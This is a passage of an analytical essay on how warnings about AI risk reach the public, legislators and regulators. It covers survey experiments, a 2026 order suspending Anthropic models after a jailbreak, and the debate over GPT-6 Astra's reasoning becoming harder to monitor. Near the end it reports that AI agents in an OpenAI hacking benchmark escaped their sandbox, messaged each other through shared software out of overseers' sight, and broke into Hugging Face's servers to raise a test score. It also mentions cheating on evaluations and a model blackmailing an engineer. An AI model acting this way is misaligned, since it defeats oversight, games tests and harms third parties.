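The result on safety testing is also weakened because readers answered different questions on that topic before and after, in a fixed order, so the questions could account for some of the change. This matters less when researchers compare two groups who answered the same questions, as they did for human-like wording, but the Doomsday analysis compared one group only with itself.

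Readers of doomsday coverage also described a chatbot conversation in more human-like terms when using their own words. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671 and describe a similar value elsewhere as weak.

The experiment suggests that a warning's content matters more than whether it uses human-like verbs. But it compared mild differences in neutral texts, so it did not test a headline accusing a model of having "lied, cheated". Such a headline changes the factual claim as well as the verbs.

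### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other harms

Some critics of the 2023 pause letter thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI.

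The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms. In all three experiments, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one kind of risk makes readers worry less about the other. It does not show whether extinction warnings take up time that reporters or officials would otherwise spend on present harms.

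A live event can also change views, at least for an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and from the audience.

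About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar catastrophe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much respondents already knew about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
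|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The percentages for the smallest groups are imprecise. The 60% represents nine people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 80%, and only two of the experts changed their estimates. The people with little prior knowledge also had the largest rise in confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity, but it could equally mean that an hour with a persuasive speaker makes newcomers surer than they should be.

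The survey had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The audience was also unusually worried before the talk, with a median estimate in the range of 40–60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The survey is therefore weak evidence about ordinary readers and provides no evidence about warnings of near-term harm.

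### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Reporters and campaigners may leave out a caveat like Baronchelli's because they expect it to weaken the message. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such caveats in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, using facts about subjects such as migration and climate change.

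People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

None of the experiments involved AI warnings, and a migration statistic is not a warning of danger. Still, the results suggest that safety organisations lose little by publishing a range with a headline figure. "7 of 100 runs, with a likely range of 3% to 14%" is also harder to distort than a statement that a model "sometimes" resists shutdown. Publishing a range does not help when there is no number to give, as with GPT-6.1 Astra.

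### More concern is not the same as action

The studies by Hou et al. and by Kestin and Soares recorded people's opinions soon after they had read or heard something. Neither study followed people over the next weeks or measured whether anyone stopped using a chatbot, contacted a politician or voted differently.

Readers of doomsday coverage viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, but the evidence favoured no change in how responsible they held developers for harm caused by AI. Campaigners who want stricter liability for AI companies therefore cannot assume that frightened readers will support it.

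Agreement with a general statement is also weak evidence that people will act on it. At Harvard, 93% of the people surveyed agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a July 2023 YouGov poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the same statement. Respondents did not have to rank AI against housing or health care, or give anything up.

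A single poll after a launch cannot show what the launch changed. Pollsters would have to ask comparable samples the same question shortly before and after it. With about 1,000 people in each poll and support near 70%, they could not reliably tell a shift of less than about four percentage points from chance. They would also need to ask what people had read, because a launch, a company's announcement and a safety group's warning often reach the public on the same day.

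## How officials and legislators receive warnings

Officials and legislators see the same headlines as everyone else, but they can also summon a company, ask for its confidential results or have a government laboratory test a model. Organisations can warn them in several ways, which differ in speed and in how much evidence is needed.

| Channel | Usual delay after a launch | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
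| Private briefing | Hours to weeks | Answers that satisfy the people in the room, which may rest on confidential results |
| Newsletter | Days to weeks | Public statements and press reports |
| Policy memo | Weeks | Sources that staff can check, and a recommendation they can act on |
| Testimony | Weeks to months | An invitation, and answers to questions in public |
| Formal comment | Depends on when an agency asks | Written arguments and sources on the agency's chosen questions |
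| International AI Safety Report | Months to a year | Published research that a large group of experts has reviewed |

### Channels in use

In late April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview three weeks earlier, and US financial officials had called in bank chiefs on the day of the announcement. Staff can question a company in a briefing, but outsiders can't check what the company told them.

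Legislators also request briefings. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats announced that two committee members had asked the company why it had not noticed the activity sooner.

A newsletter reaches more offices but usually carries second-hand evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* summarised two government interventions and METR's finding about cheating. The center marked claims from press reports with "reportedly", but it stated a forecast as fact when it wrote that government involvement "will be the norm" for future releases.

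Memo writers have time to use outside tests, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did with Mythos.

Witnesses have less control over timing, because a committee decides whom to invite and when. Members of Congress who want testimony may also have to ask for it. On 10 August, 19 House members urged the Speaker to arrange immediate hearings with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

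The International AI Safety Report is the slowest channel because its writers review published research and many experts comment on the drafts. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The writers soon concluded that AI was changing too fast for a yearly report and began issuing shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second followed a month later and covered safeguards and risk management.

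The Key Updates shorten the wait between editions to months, which is still too long for officials who need advice when a model launches. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after the second full edition came out. The report is more useful to officials for checking whether a new warning fits what researchers already know.

### Stories and expert information

Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes a field experiment that measured how legislators respond to emails. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical issue.

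The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links to further material, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories increased it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective.

Both figures are relative increases. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, for example, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story. A click shows interest rather than agreement, and it may have come from a legislator's assistant. The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT's release, when legislators had heard far fewer warnings about AI.

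In an LSE article, Schiff and Schiff (2024) reported that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Organisations that send everyone the same email will therefore mostly reach offices that already have help. Some US legislatures meet for only a month a year and probably need the information more.

The main result for safety organisations is that they can lead with a story instead of technical evidence, even when the subject is technical. An account of a model blackmailing an engineer may get as many clicks as a table of test results. If so, the sender has to state the test conditions in the story itself, because many readers will never open the link.

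### Public comments on AI rules

A US federal agency that proposes a rule must generally invite written comments and consider them before deciding. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what evidence people submit this way. They collected comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each docket in the study was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a guidance document.

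The researchers started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664. They removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, and dropped near-identical comments from mass campaigns. They then used an AI model to extract the citations and sorted the sources into websites, research articles, government resources and legal sources.

A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table gives other commenters' citations as a multiple of the number in business comments of the same length. A dagger marks differences from business that are not reliable.

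| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

In their public comments, businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, and mostly cited websites. This is evidence against the common worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues note that companies have other ways to influence policy, including lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

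The researchers interpreted the differences using roles taken from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" backs a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice, while an "honest broker" offers evidence that widens it. They cast businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations as honest brokers, because the civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source. They placed universities and government bodies closer to the "science arbiter", who answers factual questions within their expertise.

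Tran and colleagues' counts are more convincing than their labels, because they did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used each source. By this measure, a campaign group could look like an honest broker by citing fifty papers that all favour a ban. It is also possible for a company to set out several options fairly without citing anything.

Self-citation complicates the labels further. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own work, but 38 of them made 54.8% of the self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, more than any other type. Tran and colleagues therefore suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors.

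They treat heavy self-citation as a sign that a commenter is narrowing the evidence. That is reasonable when a think tank cites its own opinions, but less so when an evaluator cites a test that nobody else had the access to run.

About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not been peer-reviewed when the comment was submitted. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Regulators who insisted on peer review would lose much of the recent evidence that both companies and their critics use.

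The study cannot show whether any of this evidence changed a rule. Many of the consultations had not produced a regulation, and the dockets concern AI policy generally, so few comments would have been responses to a launch. The study also excludes mass comments, a tactic that suits campaign groups, although Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found such comments had little measurable influence. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no accompanying change to the binding text.

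### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's strongest response to a launch in 2026 began when researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released the model to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against its use for hacking. The jailbreak got past those safeguards, and Amazon, which offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service, told Anthropic.

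Fortune (2026), citing two sources familiar with Amazon, reported that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged to discuss something else. The next day, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours.

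The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said the government had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to go along with officials. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of discussion, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding". It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases, according to LBC.

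Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and the main outside expert in the public accounts, sided with Anthropic. She had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she said the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She thought Amazon's researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system would ask, and that the model had answered as intended.

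An open letter against the order made the related argument that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. Fortune (2026) also relayed a claim from Axios' unnamed source that choosing Moussouris as the reviewer may have angered officials and contributed to the order. If so, consulting an outside expert made things worse for Anthropic, but one anonymous source is weak evidence for that.

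Anthropic's earlier warnings probably made the jailbreak seem more serious to officials. The company had spent two months telling them that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so it was poorly placed to persuade them that a way around the safeguards was minor. It described the jailbreak as "narrow" and no more useful to attackers than other public models.

The government allowed trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it had worked with officials on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had helped "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

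Amazon's finding therefore appears to have prompted the order, and Anthropic's new safeguards appear to have helped end it. Lutnick's words suggest that officials did some testing before they lifted the restrictions, but they published no results. It is also unclear whether they tested the model before imposing the order. No public account describes a safety organisation taking part in either decision. Because of the order, the UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, could no longer use Mythos.

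### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On the day Anthropic's partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said the government had asked it to delay the wider launch. The Center for AI Safety reported that the White House had cybersecurity concerns similar to those behind the Anthropic order. OpenAI complied but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The general release followed on 9 July.

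The government's request clearly caused the delay, but the cause of the request is harder to establish. METR published its finding about cheating only on the day the limited release began. Officials could have seen the finding earlier, but there is no public evidence that they did, and the finding did not concern hacking.

The universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute found had a more visible effect, since OpenAI said it had dealt with them before the general release. This shows that government testing changed the safeguards, but not that it led US officials to request or end the delay.

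In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain both cases. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but objected to decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked which agencies tested models, who made the decisions, what would lead the government to lift a restriction, and whether independent experts could take part in the testing.

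These questions indicate much of what was missing from the public record. An executive order already provided for voluntary government review before release, but the senators wrote that many questions remained about how the review would work. Without published criteria, an evaluator cannot know which results would matter to officials, and the public cannot tell whether evidence or a phone call led to a delay.

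The senators also worried about driving customers to Chinese models. They pointed out that Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models had refused its requests.

### What safety organisations said about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major launch, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, drew more public criticism from safety organisations. In the days before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, in part of the model.

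Normally, a model feeds its written reasoning back through all its layers to produce the next step. In a looped Transformer, some layers process their own output several times before anything becomes text. This can save a lot of computing power, but people cannot read the reasoning inside the loop.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, agents harder to monitor, collected the reactions:

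- Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines".
- Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the technique "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.
- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, worried that other companies would go further. He asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

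Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring models' reasoning. He and colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep that reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to such design changes. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), he blamed "confused reporting" for the risk that companies would now race towards models nobody could monitor.

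OpenAI's system card then confirmed the critics' claim that monitoring had become harder. It reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The measurement does not show that looping caused the decrease, which was the point Pachocki disputed.

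### Congress asks about Astra

Outside findings can reach Congress quickly. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman six days after the launch (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He cited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which was two weeks old, and a warning from safety researchers that Astra's design could make such investigations harder. He asked OpenAI why it had released a model that was harder to monitor, and whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood, another research group, could see.

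The letter's six footnotes also show that a legislator needs little evidence before asking questions. They cite METR's report, The New York Times, a website about agents' activity on an abandoned German site, a Hacker News discussion and two posts on X. These sources are enough to justify a question, but Blumenthal also claimed that the changes had made Astra "more prone to deception", and he gave no measurement of that. A model that is harder to monitor is not necessarily more deceptive, and Astra had drawn fewer misalignment flags than its predecessor in OpenAI's own simulation.

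Evaluators' caveats also reached Congress, where one representative used them to argue for more disclosure. According to TNW's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs of the attack, and the company replied without providing them. In a follow-up letter from his office, Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publication. He added that the investigators themselves had acknowledged they could not rule out errors in their analysis.

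Senator Chris Van Hollen made the most direct demand about Astra's release in a letter to OpenAI dated 10 September. According to Sina's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, he noted that OpenAI presented Astra as one of its safest models although Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. He asked what risk standard OpenAI had applied, whether US agencies had assessed the model, and whether there had been further incidents. He wanted OpenAI to give technical information to three federal agencies and to reply by 17 September. He wrote that OpenAI should stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that it could monitor them well enough.

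OpenAI's public reply did not address that demand. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the Hugging Face attack an important moment for AI safety and said the company had investigated it extensively and published a detailed report. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported this as a response to both Van Hollen and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who had opened an investigation into the attack the same day. The reply suited Hawley's questions better, since Van Hollen had also asked about a model already on the market.

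On 29 September, twelve days after his deadline, Van Hollen posted that he was "still waiting for answers to key questions" (reproduced in lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*). He welcomed OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but said that without mandatory standards the public was just trusting the companies.

One of his questions has a partial answer. According to a summary of Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, Altman said the administration had reviewed Astra before its release and called the process productive. The government did not disclose how the review worked. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also released the model in stages, starting with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses first. It is not publicly known whether officials asked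 for the staged release, as they had with GPT-5.6.

### Officials who distrust the warnings

Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the company being regulated. The motive is plausible because a large developer can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor. The events of June do not fit the theory well, because Anthropic lost its best public model for eighteen days. That loss does not settle what the company intended, since a strategy can backfire.

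The charge is weaker against organisations that do not sell models, though they too gain influence and donations when people are worried. Some of them share part of Sacks's suspicion, since the November statement against Anthropic also accused the company of self-serving lobbying. Officials who treat Anthropic and its critics as one lobby miss this disagreement.

Other sceptics expect safety warnings to produce too little regulation. Tran and colleagues cite research by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that technical claims about safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

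Wildeford's comment on Astra answers the charge of fear-mongering better than a general assurance of good faith would. He named a specific use of readable reasoning in an investigation that had just taken place, and officials could check it. About forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, had also warned in July 2025 that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was fragile (TNW, 2026), so outsiders had not invented the concern to attack the company.

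Officials may also suspect that a legislator is using a scare as a pretext. Blumenthal used his letter to promote his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. He and Hawley had introduced the bill in September 2025, almost a year before Astra's launch, so the launch gave him a new argument for a policy he already supported.

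## How much evidence a warning needs and what a false alarm costs

An organisation that suspects a danger in a new model can make two kinds of mistake. It can warn of a harm that doesn't happen (a false alarm) or stay silent about one that does (a miss). Better evidence would reduce both, but it takes time to collect, and the harm may happen first.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule compares what a warning can save with what it costs. An organisation should warn if

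p × r × L > C + (1 − p) × k

where

- p is the chance of the harm
- r is the share of the loss that a warning would avert
- L is the loss
- C is the cost of the precautions people take in response
- k is the future value lost through a false alarm, because people pay less attention to later warnings.

Suppose a tester thinks a new model has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, in any unit. A warning would avert half that loss, but the precautions would cause a loss of 4 whether or not the danger is real, and a false alarm would cause a further loss of k. The expected benefit of warning is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10, and the expected loss from it is 4 + 0.98k. The warning is therefore worthwhile only if k is below about 6.1.

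That limit changes quickly with the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm (p) | Expected benefit | Largest k at which the warning pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | none, because the precautions alone cost more |
| 1% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 10 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 25 | 22.1 |
| 10% | 50 | 51.1 |

The limit on k is sensitive to the estimated chance of harm. It is about 22 times higher for a tester who puts the chance at 5% than for one who puts it at 1%. A tester can also start from k and work out the lowest chance of harm that justifies a warning. That chance is 0.8% if false alarms do not damage credibility, and almost 10% if k is 50.

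The decision therefore depends heavily on p and k, the two numbers people know least about. A company can estimate the cost of precautions from its budget, and past cyberattacks give some idea of the loss. But a new model has no track record from which to calculate p, and k depends on how people will react to future warnings.

### Why many false alarms can be worthwhile

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys experts about the future of AI, argues that people should put up with many false alarms when the possible loss is large. If losing a flock is a hundred times as bad as answering an alarm about a wolf, then up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. The rule gives the same answer when a warning averts the whole loss and k is zero. With k at zero in the example above, up to 124 false alarms would be worthwhile for each real harm.

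Grace also points out that the boy in the fable was lying. People now use "crying wolf" for honest warnings too, although a danger with a 2% chance of happening usually won't happen. She would rather judge people on a scored record of their predictions. This is fairer but slow, because someone who correctly gives a 2% chance to each of fifty unrelated dangers still has a 36% chance of seeing none of them happen.

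The main objection is that k is not zero. One reader replied to Grace that the shepherd loses the flock, while the neighbours mostly lose time. The neighbours may therefore stop coming when the shepherd still has good reason to call them, and then even a correct warning is useless. Warnings about AI have the same problem, because the officials and developers who would pay for precautions may not be the people who would suffer the loss.

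A rough calculation shows how large k might be. Suppose each false alarm permanently reduces people's response to later warnings by a share d, and the organisation expects to issue n more warnings like this one. Then

k = d × n × (p × r × L − C)

In the example, each warning that people heed is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If ten more warnings follow and a false alarm reduces the response to them by 10%, k is 6 and the warning is just worth issuing. If the response falls by 15%, k is 9 and the warning is not worth issuing.

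The result changes if a much greater danger lies ahead. Suppose a future warning concerns a loss of 100,000, with the other numbers unchanged. That warning would be worth 996, so even a 1% fall in response would reduce its value by about 10, which is enough to rule out today's warning. Groups that expect AI to threaten human survival later therefore have more reason than others to be careful about near-term alarms.

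### What tornado research says about k

Weather researchers have studied the effects of false alarms for years, because about three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a similar tornado would cause 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect is large, but they inferred it from casualties and did not observe whether people ignored warnings.

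In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. The odds of acting were about 18% lower where the ratio was ten points higher, assuming the researchers measured it in percentage points, as they probably did.

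However, the residents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Nearly 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, while most areas had a false-alarm ratio above 50%. Trainor and colleagues could not explain how the ratio had affected people's behaviour when people misjudged it, and they urged "significant caution" about the result.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a later survey of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, found no such effect. The actual false-alarm ratio in people's counties did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting. 58% said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess future warnings.

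These surveys could have missed a moderate effect. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been a false alarm, so there was little variation to study. In one pair of surveys, the 95% confidence interval for going from no false alarms to nothing but false alarms runs from a 25% fall in the odds of acting to a fourfold rise. In the other pair, the lower end of the interval is a 48% fall. But Trainor and colleagues' result would imply a fall of about 86%, well outside both ranges, so the two studies conflict.

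Lim and colleagues also review research on missed warnings, including a study in which missed tornadoes and false alarms both reduced trust in the National Weather Service. The rule above doesn't account for this effect. An organisation that stays silent to protect its credibility can still lose it if the harm occurs.

Precautions can be expensive even when a false alarm doesn't make people trust later warnings less. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, at a cost of $2.7 billion. Warning a smaller area reduces that cost without requiring better evidence that a tornado is coming. A safety organisation can do something similar by naming the model, the use and the users at risk instead of warning about AI in general.

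Forecasters have also tried issuing fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that they had raised their threshold for issuing warnings, which made them more likely to miss storms. Simmons saw merit in the change, but his study with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other.

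Little of this transfers directly to AI. A tornado warning covers a particular place for a short time, after which everyone can see whether it was right, whereas a warning that a model could help attackers may have no end date. Residents decide whether to spend a few minutes in shelter, while officials who act on an AI warning may delay a product or write a law. Unlike a tornado warning, an AI warning can also lead a developer to fix the source of the danger, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the harm may fail to appear because the warning worked.

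Tornado warnings also come from a single National Weather Service, while many organisations warn about AI, and the public may not remember which of them made a particular claim. If so, one group's false alarm reduces the value of everyone's warnings, and the group that raised it has too little reason to be careful. The tornado studies make it plausible that k is above zero, but they aren't enough to estimate its value for AI.

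### GPT-2, a company's alarm

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is one of the false alarms that critics mention most often. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of the text generator because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It said such misuse could happen, gave no probability, and called the decision an experiment. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

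The large-scale misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not follow. By the usual definition, the warning was a false alarm, but acting on it was not necessarily a bad decision. The main precaution, delaying a research model by nine months, had few drawbacks, so even a small chance of serious misuse could justify it. We also can't easily tell whether the delay prevented any misuse. People still disagree about the "millennium bug" for the same reason, because programmers had spent years repairing computers before January 2000 passed without major problems.

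The warning about GPT-2 came from its developer, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Critics who cite GPT-2 to show that safety campaigners exaggerate are therefore blaming campaigners for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI also did not claim that GPT-2 threatened human survival.

People remembered the false alarm, and Gary Marcus was still citing it in June 2026. But it did not make US officials ignore the next developer that restricted a model. They called in bank chiefs on the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and outside tests later partly supported Anthropic's warning. One example can't settle how large k is.

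### A safety researcher's prediction of a backlash

In 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, worried that campaigns about extinction had succeeded too early. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, he wrote, the public might look back in 2028 and find the alarm of 2023 "a bit silly", just as the real danger was approaching. Leaders who had taken a political risk by speaking up might be harder to persuade again.

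Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction was conditional. He called the scenario "reasonably likely", accepted that shorter timelines might be right, and did not say the 2023 campaigns had been a mistake. He wanted campaigners to say plainly that they did not know when such AI would arrive, and to work with researchers who study AI's present harms. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues suggest that stating uncertainty in this way probably reduces trust only slightly.

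Some readers replied that AI would keep producing impressive and worrying results, so nobody would think the danger had been imaginary. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that this was a strong counterargument and "plausible-to-likely". Another reader instead expected people to enjoy AI's benefits and conclude that the warnings had slowed down something harmless.

It is too early to score a prediction about 2028. By late 2026, critics mainly accused people who warned about AI of having a commercial or political motive, and relatively few argued that a deadline had passed. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so concern inside the industry had not faded.

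Campaigners' best-known warnings, including the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, are also hard to count as false alarms because they didn't predict a catastrophe by a certain year. A person can reasonably ask for a precaution against something that will probably not happen, so a request for regulation is not a prediction that disaster will follow without it, though critics sometimes treat it as one. But a warning without a date or a probability can't be part of the kind of record that Grace wants to score.

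### The attack on Hugging Face

Several people had warned in general terms about harms like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, and agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate.

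OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents broke both restrictions. They used shared software as a message board, reached the internet, decided that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

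The agents did all this to improve a test score, but the score did not improve. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some agents had already found the secret code that OpenAI's scoring required but wrongly believed they also had to show how they had got it.

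#### Who had predicted it

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it wrote that the event matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", as KQED reported. This claim can be checked against three earlier warnings, which came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an article in Fortune (2026), and exercises that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) recalled after the attack in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

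| Source and date | What it warned of | How firmly | Match with July's events |
|---|---|---|---|
| IST, April and June 2025 | Loss of control at an AI laboratory, with monitoring too slow to cope | A scenario for an exercise | The setting and the slow response |
| Fortune, March 2026 | Agents able to do anything a person can do on a computer | Stated as already possible | The capability, in general terms |
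| METR, May 2026 | Agents inside AI companies starting small "rogue deployments", or running without permission | "Plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity | The setting and the lack of permission |

METR's warning was the closest, because it concerned agents inside four named companies, including OpenAI, and came out less than two months before the attack. But METR wrote "plausibly", which could mean anything from a few per cent to more than half, so nobody can calculate how good the forecast was. IST's title claims more than its exercises can support, since a team can rehearse a scenario without predicting it.

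Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one concern in the job had been models cheating their way through a company's infrastructure. Herbert-Voss also said this after the event, but it suggests that people inside the company had thought about the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute had provided a different kind of evidence by measuring how well models carried out long simulated attacks. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The simulations had been a good guide to capability, but they did not test whether a model would attack a real company without being told to.

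#### The alarms OpenAI missed

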